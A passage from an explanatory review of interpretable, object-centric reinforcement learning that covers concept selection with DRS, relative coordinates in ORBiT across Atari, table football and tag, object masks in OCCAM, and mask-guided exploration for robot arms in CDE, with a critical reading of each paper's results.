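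Moving the ladders would be another good test. A network that has learned "left of the ladder, on the same platform" should still work, while one that has learned where moving right earns reward in a particular layout might not. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues had tested BlendRL on a version of Kangaroo with relocated ladders, but the GRAIL paper reports no such test.

### What people and other software still supply

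GRAIL learns what each relation means, but it is given the list of predicates and the rules that connect them to actions. Facts that aren't spatial, such as low oxygen or a full load of divers, keep fixed definitions.

A language model writes the rules, following the procedure from BlendRL, but people supply much of the content. For Kangaroo, the BlendRL prompt stated that the player should move right to reach the ladder if the player is to its left and on the same level. GPT-4o mainly translated this sentence into logical notation. People also had to choose the major achievements for the first stage and remove the enemies, which requires a game that allows such changes.

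The object lists come from OCAtari, and BlendRL's results suggest that a detector's mistakes would hurt the agent. When Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues hid between 10% and 50% of the objects from trained agents, performance dropped significantly. If an enemy is missing from the list, the logic policy can't take it into account, and the blending rules may not hand control to the neural policy.

Shindo, Rößler and colleagues hope to learn relations among three or more objects, such as "between", and to train everything in one stage. The networks could easily accept another pair of offsets, but the alignment loss would be harder to extend. With 49 values for each of four offsets, the grid would have 49⁴, or nearly 5.8 million, points to check for a single relation.

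## Choosing which concepts the policy needs

GRAIL starts from a short list of predicates, whereas SCoBots apply four functions to every pair of objects. With n objects there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten objects give 45 pairs and 180 relational concepts. Few people could follow a policy that uses so many. Delfosse and colleagues warn that irrelevant concepts also make training harder, because the agent may respond to noise. Which concepts are irrelevant depends on the game. Colour is useless in Pong, but in MsPacman it distinguishes vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones.

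The number of concepts grows even faster when they are all yes/no. Ye and colleagues gave their Pong agent seven concepts, but it would have needed 1,848 if every possible value had its own yes/no concept.

A person who knows the game can prune the list of concepts by hand, as with SCoBots. Testing every combination is infeasible because there are about 10²⁶ ways to choose 20 concepts out of 180, and each test would require training an agent. In April 2026, Raman, Milani and Fang proposed an automatic method called Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS).

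### States that look alike

DRS keeps a concept if dropping it would make the policy confuse states that need different actions. In Pong, the vertical distance between the ball and the paddle is worth keeping, because without it the agent may be unable to determine which way to move. The ball's colour doesn't affect which way the agent should move, so the policy doesn't need it.

To measure how much a confusion could matter, DRS compares the Q-values of two states, s and s′. Their Q-distance is the largest difference for any single action:

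D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

A set of concepts merges two states if every concept in the set has the same value in both. The abstraction error ε is the largest Q-distance between any two merged states. If π* is the best policy and π_c is the best policy that sees only the chosen concepts, then for every state

V^π*(s) − V^π_c(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²

The bound goes back to *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017), which covers merged states in general. Merging can shift the Q-values by up to ε/(1 − γ), because errors about later steps add up. The agent may then overrate the action it takes and underrate a better one, which doubles the possible loss. It can make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the loss by another 1/(1 − γ).

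### Four squares in a row

A small example shows how informative the bound is. An agent stands on one of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. At each step it either stays or moves one square to the right, and moving right from square 4 leaves it there. The reward is 1 for a step that begins on an even square and 0 for any other step. With γ = 0.9, no state can have a value above 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

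The best policy is to stay on even squares and move right from odd ones. The table gives the Q-values under that policy, and the value of each square to an agent that always moves right.

| Square | Q(stay) | Q(right) | Value if the agent always moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 8.19 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose the policy may use only one concept, and the agent is equally likely to start on any square. With the parity concept, "the square is even", the agent can follow the best policy, for an average value of (9 + 10 + 9 + 10)/4 = 9.5. With the concept "the square is in the right half", it can't tell square 1 from square 2, or square 3 from square 4. If it stays put in either half, it earns nothing when it starts on that half's odd square, so its best option is to always move right, for an average value of about 9.07.

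For "right half", ε is 1.9, because staying is worth 10 on square 2 but only 8.1 on square 1. The bound is 2 × 1.9/0.1² = 380, although no value exceeds 10 and the largest actual loss is 0.9, on square 2. The parity concept loses nothing, but it still has an ε of 0.9 and a bound of 180, because moving right is worth 10 on square 4 and 9.1 on square 2. This difference counts towards ε even though the agent never needs to move right from either square.

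The bound ranks the two concepts correctly but guarantees nothing about either. Abel and colleagues call it meaningless once it reaches the highest possible value. With rewards between 0 and 1, this happens whenever ε is at least (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 in this example. At γ = 0.99, where values can reach 100, this threshold is only 0.005.

### Covering pairs of states

DRS needs Q-values, so Raman and colleagues first train an ordinary policy without concepts. They record the states it visits and train a separate network to estimate the Q-values. A person supplies the candidate yes/no concepts, such as "the ball is above the centre of the screen".

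A set of candidate concepts separates a pair of recorded states if at least one concept in the set has different values in the two states. DRS looks for the k concepts that together separate the most pairs, giving more weight to pairs with a large Q-distance. The chosen set must also separate a minimum share of the pairs in which the trained policy takes different actions. Raman and colleagues set this minimum at 75% and lower it in steps of 5 percentage points if no set of k concepts can reach it.

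The underlying selection problem is provably NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, but DRS took less than ten minutes in every environment tested. In Pong, the 228 candidate concepts could in theory combine in 2²²⁸ ways, but 200,000 steps of play produced only 1,951 distinct cases to consider.

The strict form of DRS must separate the pairs in order of Q-distance, largest first. Raman and colleagues prove that this gives the lowest possible ε for k concepts when there is no required share. If the estimated Q-values are off by at most δ, ε rises by at most 4δ. In their experiments, they dropped the strict order because it was too restrictive and lowered performance in cart-pole, so the version they tested has no such guarantee.

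A second version, DRS-log, accounts for errors in the network's concept predictions. A few errors can give the two most different states the same concept values, so the worst-case ε can't guide the choice of concepts when predictions are imperfect. DRS-log instead uses each concept's accuracy to estimate how likely a pair of states is to remain separated.

### Results in four games and a diabetes simulator

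Raman and colleagues tested DRS on cart-pole, Pong, Boxing, a MiniGrid task with a key and a door, and Glucose. In Glucose, the agent chooses insulin doses every five minutes for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The concepts are thresholds on six quantities, including blood sugar, recent carbohydrate intake and the insulin still active in the body. The reward penalises blood sugar that is too high or too low. Both the patient and the measurements come from a simulator, although Raman and colleagues describe this as a real-world healthcare setting.

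Raman and colleagues compared DRS with three simpler ways of choosing concepts. One picks at random, "variance" gives priority to concepts that are true about half the time, and "greedy" gives priority to concepts that leave the least variation in Q-values among states with the same answer. Each method could keep a quarter of the candidates (3 of 12 in cart-pole, 11 of 44 in MiniGrid and 57 of 228 in Pong). The table shows how much more reward the agent earned with DRS than with the best alternative, averaged over six training runs. In the last column, the agent used predicted concepts, a random half of which the researchers corrected.

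| Environment | Lead with true concepts | Lead with half the predicted concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 159% | 40% |
| MiniGrid | 28% | 87% |
| Boxing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Pong | none | 4% |
| Glucose | 44% | not tested |

The leads are large in cart-pole and MiniGrid and negligible in Boxing. For Glucose, an appendix gives a lead of 131% for what appears to be the same number of concepts, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

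In MiniGrid, DRS selected three of the four concepts for the direction the agent is facing, which the variance and greedy methods left out. The agent needs its direction to choose between turning and walking on, even though direction doesn't indicate how close the agent is to its goal.

Raman and colleagues also ran the four games with concepts that a network predicted from images. The predictors were at least 95% accurate for each concept except the velocities in cart-pole, where accuracy could be as low as 85%. DRS and DRS-log were both best or joint best in MiniGrid, Pong and Boxing, and at least 58% ahead in cart-pole.

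Oddly, DRS did poorly in Pong with true concepts but well with predicted ones. Raman and colleagues say that its choices make better use of uncertainty. Another possible reason is that the predicted concepts carried more information, because the policy received the predictor's raw score for each concept instead of a yes or no. A high score for "the ball is above the centre" may mean that the ball is far above it, which a "yes" can't convey. This would be a form of leakage, and the experiment doesn't rule it out.

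Good selection can't make up for too few concepts or inaccurate ones. Cart-pole agents with two concepts scored at most 38 out of 100. With three concepts and 95% accuracy they scored 77, but at 85% accuracy they scored 43 or less. In MiniGrid, more accurate concepts mainly sped up training, while using more concepts raised the final score.

### Matching a hand-picked list

Raman and colleagues compared DRS with human choices on the bird images that Koh and colleagues had used. The full dataset has 312 attributes, and most researchers use the same 112. When DRS could keep 112, it selected exactly those. With only 80, its accuracy was within 0.6% of that with the standard 112.

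This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the standard list was based on how common attributes are, not on experts judging which ones matter. Koh and colleagues first gave each species the attributes that most of its photographs showed, then kept every attribute that at least 10 of the 200 species had. Selecting by variance recovers the same list almost by definition, since rarer attributes vary less across the images. DRS also tends to select common attributes, because an attribute that 10 species share separates 10 × 190 = 1,900 pairs of species, while one that only 2 species share separates 2 × 198 = 396. Raman and colleagues report that variance found the same 112 attributes, so this test can't show that DRS is better than variance at recognising relevant concepts.

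Koh and colleagues removed 8 of the 18 signs from the x-ray data because each had the same value in at least 95% of the training images. These signs had too few positive examples to learn from, and including them made the predicted grades less accurate.

### How much corrections help

A shorter list should also make interventions more effective, because a person who corrects a few concepts is more likely to correct one that matters. The last column of the earlier table is consistent with this, but it doesn't show how much the corrections helped, because it compares selection methods with each other and DRS was already ahead before any corrections. In cart-pole, correcting half the concepts raised DRS's reward by 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. In the other three games, Raman and colleagues undertrained the predictors and policies to leave more mistakes to correct, so the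 gains for a well-trained agent could be smaller.

The paper also presents a theorem that a set of concepts with a lower ε continues to perform better than one with a higher ε, however many concepts a person corrects. But the theorem assumes that a lower ε means a better policy when all concepts are accurate, and that improving accuracy never changes which of two sets is better. The second assumption doesn't always hold in the paper's experiments, where DRS-log can fall behind after corrections because it selects concepts to suit the original error rates.

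The order of corrections matters too. For x-rays, Koh and colleagues measured in advance which concept helped most when corrected and always corrected that one first, so two corrections were enough for a large improvement. For birds, they corrected groups of related attributes in random order, and accuracy didn't rise much until they had corrected several groups. Raman and colleagues also chose concepts at random, so a person who knew where to start might gain more than 7% in cart-pole.

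Some corrections make a model worse. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) cites the explanation that ordinary training does not optimise a model's performance after a correction. One remedy is to make corrections during training and penalise wrong answers both before and after them, with a heavier penalty after. That work concerns classifiers, but Raman and colleagues used ordinary staged training, so their policy was not trained with corrected values.

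Interventions can also test whether a policy uses a concept at all. *Escaping Local Views* describes a team of agents that won all its games in a StarCraft combat task. Holding one learned concept at 0 throughout the game cut the win rate to 0–10%, depending on the concept, and holding it at 1 cut the rate to 30–70%. Although each figure comes from only ten games, such large drops show that the policy depended on these concepts, but not that it was right to do so.

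### Useful concepts and shortcuts

DRS has the same limitation, because it measures how useful a concept is to an already trained policy. That policy doesn't have to be very good, since DRS worked equally well in MiniGrid when the original policy had trained for only 100,000 steps. A policy that plays well for the wrong reason could be a bigger problem than a weak one.

Suppose the original Pong policy follows the enemy's paddle instead of the ball. It then acts differently depending on whether the enemy is above or below its own paddle. Concepts about the enemy separate those states, so DRS would count them as relevant to the decision. The candidates Raman and colleagues used for Pong include the enemy's height, speed and distance from the ball. Selection by usefulness could therefore keep the concepts that a person would prune.

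The problem could arise even if the original policy follows the ball. The heights of the ball and the enemy's paddle are almost perfectly correlated in the standard game, so "the enemy is in the upper half" separates nearly the same states as "the ball is in the upper half". Because DRS can keep only a few concepts, it is unlikely to keep both, and small differences in the recorded states could determine which one it keeps. If it kept only the enemy's height, the new agent would have to learn the shortcut.

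This is an inference from how DRS works, and nobody appears to have tested it. A direct test would count how many of the 57 concepts chosen for Pong involve the enemy, then have the resulting agent play the Lazy Enemy variant. Adding states from that variant to the selection data might prevent the problem, because the ball's height changes there while the enemy's doesn't, so only concepts about the ball would separate those states. Removing concepts that involve the enemy from the candidates before DRS runs would be simpler, but both fixes require someone to suspect the enemy's paddle first.

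## Relative coordinates, from Atari to simulated table football

Besides selecting concepts, a list can be kept short by measuring every object's position from the same point. If one of ten objects is the reference point, nine offsets describe where everything is. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of input in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, using Atari games, a simulated football table and a small game of tag.

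They call the reference object the anchor and the input ORCA, for Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor. Their agent, ORBiT, is a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that acts on ORCA inputs. They don't claim to have invented relative coordinates. Robots and teams of agents often observe the world from their own position, whereas object lists for Atari usually give positions measured from a corner of the screen.

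### Two scenes in Asterix

In Asterix, the player runs along horizontal platforms and collects objects such as cauldrons. Derstroff and colleagues illustrate the problem with two scenes, shown here with positions given as (row, column):

| Scene | Asterix | Cauldron | Cauldron relative to Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper platform | (1, 0) | (1, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Lower platform | (3, 4) | (3, 9) | (0, 5) |

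In both scenes the cauldron is five columns to the right, so the agent should run right. With absolute coordinates, however, all four input numbers differ between the scenes. A network that has learned to run right on the upper platform, where the inputs are 1, 0, 1 and 5, may not do the same when they are 3, 4, 3 and 9. It could learn that only the difference matters, but it would earn just as many points by learning a separate response for each platform. With relative coordinates the two inputs are identical, so the agent has to learn the response only once.

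### What the subtraction guarantees

For each object i, ORCA outputs

[cᵢ, R(pᵢ − pₐ), R(vᵢ − vₐ)]

Here cᵢ is the object's type, pᵢ its position and vᵢ its velocity, and pₐ and vₐ are the anchor's position and velocity. R rotates the result so that the anchor always faces the same way. In the Atari games and table football, the anchor has no meaningful heading, so R does nothing and the formula reduces to two subtractions.

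If the whole scene moves by some amount b, every position gains b, and

(pᵢ + b) − (pₐ + b) = pᵢ − pₐ

If the scene rotates, the anchor's heading rotates with it and R cancels the rotation. The input doesn't change, so the policy gives every action the same probability as before. This holds for any policy, trained or untrained.

The offset between any two objects is still available, since subtracting one object's relative position from another's cancels the anchor's position. But the input loses the anchor's own position and velocity. If the paddle is the anchor and the ball rises at the same speed, the ball appears to stand still. Fixed objects can supply this missing information, because a ladder that seems to slide left shows that the player is moving right.

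GRAIL's relation networks receive offsets too, but each of them judges one relation between two objects. ORBiT receives the whole scene at once.

### Slots and sets

The usual network for object lists joins all the rows into one long vector. For example, the first few numbers might always describe the player and the next few the first enemy. Each slot in the vector has its own weights, so what the network learns about an enemy in slot 2 doesn't carry over to slot 3. The network also can't represent every object in a scene with more objects than slots.

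ORBiT passes each object through the same small layer, which turns it into 128 numbers. Three transformer layers then update each object's numbers using a weighted average over all the objects, with weights the network computes from the objects. This works for 3 objects or 30, in any order. ORBiT then averages the results into one vector and computes the action probabilities from it. New objects must still belong to one of the types the designers listed before training.

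### Thirteen Atari games

Derstroff and colleagues trained each type of agent five times on each of 13 games, for 40 million frames per run. They used ground-truth objects from OCAtari and, in most games, made the player the anchor. The scores below are human-normalised and average the middle half of the results. The other columns show how much of its score each agent lost when the researchers shifted the scene, shuffled the order of the objects or altered the game with HackAtari, without training the agent further.

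| Agent | Score | Lost when shifted | Lost when shuffled | Lost in altered games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, absolute | 0.54 | 50% | about 0 | 30% |
| Transformer, relative (ORBiT) | 1.10 | about 1% | about 0 | 4% |
| Fixed-vector network, absolute | 0.62 | 44% | 85–93% | 62% |
| Fixed-vector network, relative | 0.77 | 5% | 85–93% | 7% |
| Image-based network | 0.69 | 88% | not applicable | 7% |

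Relative coordinates doubled the transformer's score and raised the fixed-vector network's by about a quarter. With absolute coordinates, both agents scored below the image-based network even though they received perfect object lists.

An aggregate of 1.10 doesn't mean that ORBiT plays every game at a human level or better than the other agents. The image-based network had the higher average in 8 of the 13 games, though in some of them the difference was small. ORBiT's lead comes mostly from Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Tennis. These are the averages for seven of the games:

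| Game | Transformer, absolute | ORBiT | Fixed vector, absolute | Fixed vector, relative | Image-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10,848 | 213,542 | 1,226 | 1,265 | 2,800 |
| Boxing | −11 | 90 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Freeway | 31 | 32 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Kangaroo | 4,946 | 3,526 | 4,344 | 3,756 | 6,188 |
| MsPacman | 217 | 2,449 | 2,399 | 3,643 | 3,907 |
| Pong | 18 | 13 | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Tennis | 12 | 18 | 8 | 22 | −6 |

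Results were mixed on Asterix, the game that motivates the method. ORBiT scored about 20 times as much as the same transformer with absolute coordinates, but the fixed-vector network gained almost nothing from switching to relative coordinates. That network's main difficulty therefore can't have been having to relearn the same response on each platform.

In Boxing and MsPacman, much of ORBiT's gain comes from fixing a transformer that had barely learned to play with absolute coordinates, since the fixed-vector network did well in both games with the same coordinates. In Kangaroo, the absolute transformer's higher average comes from a single run that scored 12,680. In Pong, the fixed-vector network still scored 18 without absolute positions, although Derstroff and colleagues suspect that the game is harder without them.

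### Shifted screens and altered games

The shift test mainly confirms the algebra, because an agent whose inputs don't change can't behave differently. Derstroff and colleagues attribute the small remaining losses to chance. The other agents' poor results are more informative. The image-based network lost 88% of its score when the picture moved within its empty border, although nothing about the game had changed.

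Altered games are a harder test, because they change the relations between objects as well. With the enemy hidden in Pong, both agents with absolute coordinates fell to about −20, while ORBiT scored 14 and the fixed-vector network with relative coordinates scored 18. It isn't obvious why, since the enemy's height measured from the agent's own paddle is still an excellent stand-in for the ball's, so the shortcut remained available. Perhaps the agents with relative coordinates followed the ball after all, or perhaps a missing enemy disturbed their inputs less. Lazy Enemy could have distinguished between these explanations, but the experiments didn't include it.

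The image-based network's results are also puzzling. It scored 17 in Pong whether or not the enemy was visible, whereas Delfosse and colleagues had found that such agents played no better than random when the enemy was hidden. It also kept its full score in Freeway when the cars were stopped, although most image-based agents in earlier tests scored close to zero. The altered games may have worked differently from those in the earlier tests, but Derstroff and colleagues don't discuss the difference in results.

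The 4% average loss also excludes the most extreme results. On the second level of MsPacman, which has a different maze, ORBiT's score fell from 2,449 to 214. Relative coordinates, like the distances in SCoBots, don't include the walls.

### Eight motors and a fast ball

Most agents in this literature choose among a handful of joystick commands, but table football requires continuous control. In *Learning to Play Foosball*, Moos, Derstroff and colleagues (2024) built and simulated a system in which each team has 11 figurines on four rods. Each rod can slide and rotate, so a player controls eight movements at once. The ball rarely exceeds 10 metres per second in a regular game, but at that speed it travels about 17 centimetres between two decisions, on a table 1.2 metres long.

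Derstroff and colleagues trained ORBiT on this simulation by having it play against itself for about 6.6 billion steps, 660 times as many as for an Atari game. They removed rods at random from some tables during training to give the agents practice in varied situations. They used the ball as the anchor because no single figurine matters all the time. The object list included both goals, so the agent could still tell where on the table the ball was.

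They trained five agents of each type and had every agent of one type play every agent of another until the two had scored 2,000 goals between them. This makes 50,000 goals for each pair of types:

| Match | Goals |
|---|---|
| ORBiT against the transformer with absolute coordinates | 49,927 to 73 |
| ORBiT against the fixed-vector network | 49,670 to 330 |
| Fixed-vector network against the transformer with absolute coordinates | 46,105 to 3,895 |

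The first match is the best-controlled comparison because the two agents differ only in their coordinates. But the transformer with absolute coordinates was a weak opponent, and it also lost heavily to the simpler network.

The second match changes several things at once. The fixed-vector network received the positions and velocities of the rods instead of a list of figurines. According to the appendix, it also received the ball's position but not its velocity, although the original observations of Moos and colleagues include both. If that description is right, the network had to play a fast game without any input giving the ball's direction. The matches included no fixed-vector network with relative coordinates, so they can't show whether table football needs a transformer.

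They also can't show how strong ORBiT is in absolute terms, because it played only against agents from the same experiment. A match against a person or a hand-programmed opponent would measure its skill better. Derstroff and colleagues believe ORBiT is the first agent to learn the full game from scratch through self-play.

ORBiT also hasn't played on a real table. Moos and colleagues had motorised only the goalkeeper's rod on their table, and found that skills learned in simulation often got worse on the hardware. Their camera system could track the ball and how far each rod had slid, but it couldn't yet reliably measure the figurines' rotation, which ORBiT's object list includes for both teams.

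### Choosing the anchor

Tag shows how much the choice of reference point matters. The player moves around a square arena and tries to catch a fleeing target. The arena also contains five distractors that behave like the target and two stationary landmarks. In Tag, objects have headings, so ORCA rotates the scene as well as shifting it.

Relative coordinates make the task much simpler. A target with a positive sideways coordinate is always on the player's left, so the player should steer left. With absolute coordinates, the agent has to work out the direction from its position to the target's and then compare that direction with its heading.

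Derstroff and colleagues trained agents with four different anchors and counted catches in 500 steps:

| Anchor | Transformer | Fixed-vector network |
|---|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| None (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The landmark result best shows why the method works. The proof of invariance applies to any anchor, including a landmark. But landmarks never move in this arena, so subtracting a landmark's position only shifts every position by the same constant, and the agent must still learn to compare the player's position with the target's. With this anchor, the transformer did no better than with absolute coordinates. Invariance explains why an agent still works when the screen is shifted, but the agent learns faster because the player's and target's positions have already been subtracted for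 it.

When positions were given relative to the player, the fixed-vector network did nearly as well as the transformer, but the transformer could also handle scenes with more or fewer objects than it was trained on. After training with five distractors, it made between 21.9 and 22.5 catches with none, one or ten, whereas the fixed-vector network had no slots for more than five.

A person chose the anchor in every experiment. The anchor must also be present and correctly located at every step, which ground-truth objects guarantee but a detector doesn't. In DINSA, a tree was mistaken for the skier. With the skier as anchor, one such mistake would displace every object in ORBiT's input.

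### Why SCoBots hardly missed their relations

Despite these gains, the results for fixed-vector networks mostly agree with the SCoBots ablation, which used a small network of this type as its neural action selector. In that ablation, removing the relations clearly hurt neural agents in only one of nine games, Seaquest, which isn't among Derstroff and colleagues' 13. The two studies share six games: Asterix, Boxing, Freeway, Kangaroo, Pong and Tennis. Of these, Derstroff and colleagues' fixed-vector network improved only in Tennis. In the other five, its score stayed about the same or, in Kangaroo, fell by less than the variation between runs.

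Derstroff and colleagues suggest that the transformer benefited so much more because it can combine the relative positions of separate objects more flexibly. ORBiT's huge lead over the fixed-vector network in Asterix fits this explanation. Another likely reason is that absolute coordinates put the transformer at a disadvantage. The first layer of a fixed-vector network receives all the coordinates at once and can subtract one from another with weights of +1 and −1. A transformer first processes each object separately, so it has to learn which object is the player before it can compare other objects with it. With absolute coordinates, the transformer did worse than the fixed-vector network in Boxing, Tag and table football, as this second explanation would predict.

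SCoBots can supply relations alongside absolute positions, so the network can still learn a separate response for each place, whereas ORCA removes the absolute positions. The SCoBots ablation also measured scores in the original games, where an agent can do well with responses tied to particular places. Training SCoBots' small network only on offsets from the player, then testing it on a shifted screen, would connect the two sets of results.

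The football result is encouraging for concept bottlenecks because it shows that a short list of named quantities, such as a figurine's distance from the ball, can carry enough information for fast continuous control, at least in two dimensions and with perfect object data. But ORBiT selects actions with a three-layer transformer, which Derstroff and colleagues didn't try to interpret or distil into a tree, so an engineer can check what information ORBiT receives about the ball but not why it chose to shoot.

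### Filtering the image instead

Objects can also help an agent without any list of coordinates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, a 2025 paper by several of the same researchers, keeps the image and blacks out everything that isn't an object. An ordinary image-based network then plays from what is left. The method, called OCCAM, needs only a box around each object, which OCAtari supplied in the tests. It comes in four versions:

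- **Object masks** show the original pixels inside each box.
- **Binary masks** fill every box with white.
- **Class masks** fill each box with a shade that stands for the object's type.
- **Planes** give each type of object a black-and-white image of its own.

The table compares them with the full image and with a list of absolute coordinates. All the agents trained only on the original games.

| Input | Pong | Pong, Lazy Enemy | MsPacman | MsPacman, second level |
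|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 21 | −4 | 3,174 | 168 |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 5,880 | 435 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11 | 4,833 | 426 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8 | 4,549 | 384 |
| Planes | 21 | 12 | 7,188 | 264 |
| Object list | 21 | −21 | 1,697 | 73 |

The Pong results suggest that fixing the shortcut may not require named concepts. The masks still show the enemy's paddle, yet most of the agents that used them kept returning the ball when the enemy stood still. The paper's explanation is that image networks favour things that are close together, and the ball comes close to the agent's paddle while the enemy never does. But scores with binary masks and planes ranged from about −1 to 20, so some of those agents had probably learned the shortcut anyway.

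In MsPacman, the masks removed the maze and the scores went up. The agents had presumably memorised the corridors through play, because their scores collapsed on the second level. The same happened in Riverraid, where the masks hid the riverbanks. When the river became a straight channel, agents with masks fell from about 8,000 points to under 3,000, while the agent with the full image still scored 6,689. Masks gave much better protection against new colours. One colour change in Riverraid cut the full-image agent's score from 7,849 to 392 but left the binary-mask agent's score unchanged.

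A masked image isn't a concept bottleneck, because the network still receives pixels rather than named quantities. People can prune an object by leaving it out of the mask, or a whole type of object by dropping its plane, but they can't prune an individual relation. But the masked image keeps shapes and spatial layout that a list of coordinates may leave out. The later paper *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding such planes to the full image, instead of replacing it, also made agents more robust than those trained on pixels alone and let them learn from less play.

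## Objects from camera images and robot tasks

OCCAM's masks and ORBiT's coordinates both relied on software that supplied the position of every object. A robot with a camera has no game memory to read positions from, and its images are harder to turn into a list of objects than an Atari screen. Researchers have worked on parts of this problem in simulated kitchens, on robot arms and in a self-driving car, though most of their designs are looser than a strict concept bottleneck.

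### Depth, occlusion and objects out of view

In Pong, a gap of 14 pixels always means the same thing. In a camera image, it depends on how far away the objects are. An object's width in pixels is roughly

f · W / Z

where W is its real width, Z is its distance from the camera and f is a constant of the camera. If f is 400 pixels, a 5-centimetre cube half a metre away and a 10-centimetre cube a metre away are both 40 pixels wide. A gripper 30 centimetres from the camera can also appear exactly in front of a cup that stands 80 centimetres away. SCoBots' distance function would return (0, 0) for this pair, although the gripper still has half a metre to travel.

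The gripper may also hide the cup, and objects leave the view of a camera mounted on the robot whenever it turns away. An agent that acts only on the current object list then has no row for a cup that was visible a second ago. A camera on the robot's wrist has one advantage, which is that it moves with the gripper, so positions in its image are already relative to the gripper, much like ORBiT's coordinates relative to the player.

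Kitchens and streets also contain types of object that nobody listed in advance. A robot arm needs continuous movements, as in table football, so a decision tree that chooses between discrete actions such as "up" isn't enough to control it.

### Masks as training targets

*CDE* describes Concept-Driven Exploration, a method for training robot arms that see only through a wrist camera. Its concepts are the outlines of the objects that matter for the task. The researchers, including Renos Zabounidis and Joseph Campbell, who had worked on the tag-playing agents with named concepts, argue that concepts such as relative position are hard to define from colour images and a task description alone.

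Training works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and lists the objects to interact with. For "Open the microwave door", it returned "microwave door handle".
2. Grounded-SAM2, which combines a detector that accepts written descriptions with a model that outlines objects, marks the object in the first frame of each episode and tracks it from there. The result for each frame is a mask, a black-and-white image of where the object is.
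3. The policy's encoder turns the camera image into two lists of numbers, called embeddings. One, c⁺, is for frames that show the object, and the other, c⁻, is for frames that don't.
4. A small network tries to redraw the mask from c⁺.

The rest of the policy receives

c = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

where p is 1 if the mask covers at least a small number of pixels, such as 20 out of 7,056, and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore receives different features when it should reach for the handle and when it should look for it. During training, p comes from Grounded-SAM2's mask. Afterwards it comes from the redrawn mask, so the finished agent needs no vision-language model.

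The encoder learns from two losses at once, the error in the estimated Q-values and the error in the redrawn mask. The mask error also supplies a bonus:

r = task reward + k · clip(mask error, 0, 1)

Here k is a fixed weight. The abstract describes this as a reward for accuracy, but the formula gives a higher reward when the mask is wrong. This makes sense for exploration, because the network reconstructs the mask worst in views of the object that it has rarely seen. A frame without the object has an empty mask, which is presumably easy to predict, so the agent should get little reward for looking at a blank wall.

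### Success rates in five simulated tasks

The researchers tested the method on four tasks in a simulated kitchen (opening a microwave, turning a knob, flipping a switch and opening a cabinet) and on lifting a block. The agents trained for 300,000 steps and received a task reward only for success.

The baselines all used DrQ-v2, an established algorithm for learning from images. One received only the image. Another also received the mask as a fourth colour channel and earned a bonus reward for every pixel of the object in view. Two more added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. With masks from Grounded-SAM2, CDE did best on every task except the cabinet. The agent with the pixel bonus tended to stay near the object to keep it large in the image instead of using it.

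The next table shows the success rates, in percent, when the researchers changed parts of CDE:

| Version | Microwave | Knob | Switch | Cabinet | Lift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDE | 90 | 77 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| No "absent" embedding | 64 | 60 | 80 | 87 | 93 | 77 |
| Pixel bonus instead of mask-error bonus | 90 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 48 | 84 |
| No bonus | 20 | 31 | 40 | 99 | 31 | 44 |

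The bonus matters most, since removing it halves the average even though the agent still learns to redraw the masks. The "absent" embedding seems to help too, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the standard errors for the microwave and the knob are between 9 and 24 points.

The block-lifting policy, trained only in simulation, succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts on a real Franka arm. This result is compatible with a true success rate between about 44% and 97%. The researchers report no baseline on the real arm, and lifting was also the task with the best masks.

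### Learning from masks that miss the object

Grounded-SAM2's masks were often poor. The researchers compared them with the true masks by intersection over union, the area both masks cover divided by the area at least one covers. The average was 0.91 for lifting and 0.66 for the switch, but 0.23 for the microwave, 0.17 for the cabinet and 0.007 for the knob.

CDE still beat the baselines on the knob task, where the masks hardly ever overlapped the knob. It can't have learned much about the knob's position from masks like these. Perhaps the masks marked something close to the knob, so the bonus still drew the arm to the correct area. The masks may also have been better during training, because Grounded-SAM2 then tracked the object through the episode, whereas this measurement processed each frame separately.

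The researchers also flipped random pixels in correct masks. They report a success rate of at least 70% on every task with masks that were 25% accurate, while the agent that received the mask as an input fell to 30% on the switch task. This test may be easier than it sounds. If 25% accuracy means that a quarter of the pixels are right, the mask is mostly a negative of the true one and still shows the object's outline, whereas a mask with half its pixels flipped would contain no information.

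If the noise covers the whole image, nearly every mask would exceed the 20-pixel threshold, and training would rarely use the "absent" embedding. Random flips are therefore a poor substitute for the repeated mistakes of a real detector, such as those DINSA makes in Skiing.

### What a person can read in CDE

A person can check the redrawn mask to see whether the network has located the microwave handle, and can read p, a yes/no value for whether the handle is in view. But the policy acts on the embedding, whose numbers have no assigned meanings. Training for reward also shapes the embedding, so it can contain any information in the image that helps choose an action. A correct mask therefore doesn't show that the policy uses the handle's position, and the researchers report no test in which they altered an embedding to see how the arm responded.

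CDE is therefore better described as a way to speed up learning with concepts than as a readable policy. *HiMaCon* (2025) uses concepts similarly in robots that learn from demonstrations. Its policy predicts learned "manipulation concepts" alongside its actions, and these predictions guide training without restricting what information the policy can use.

### Slots: one vector per object

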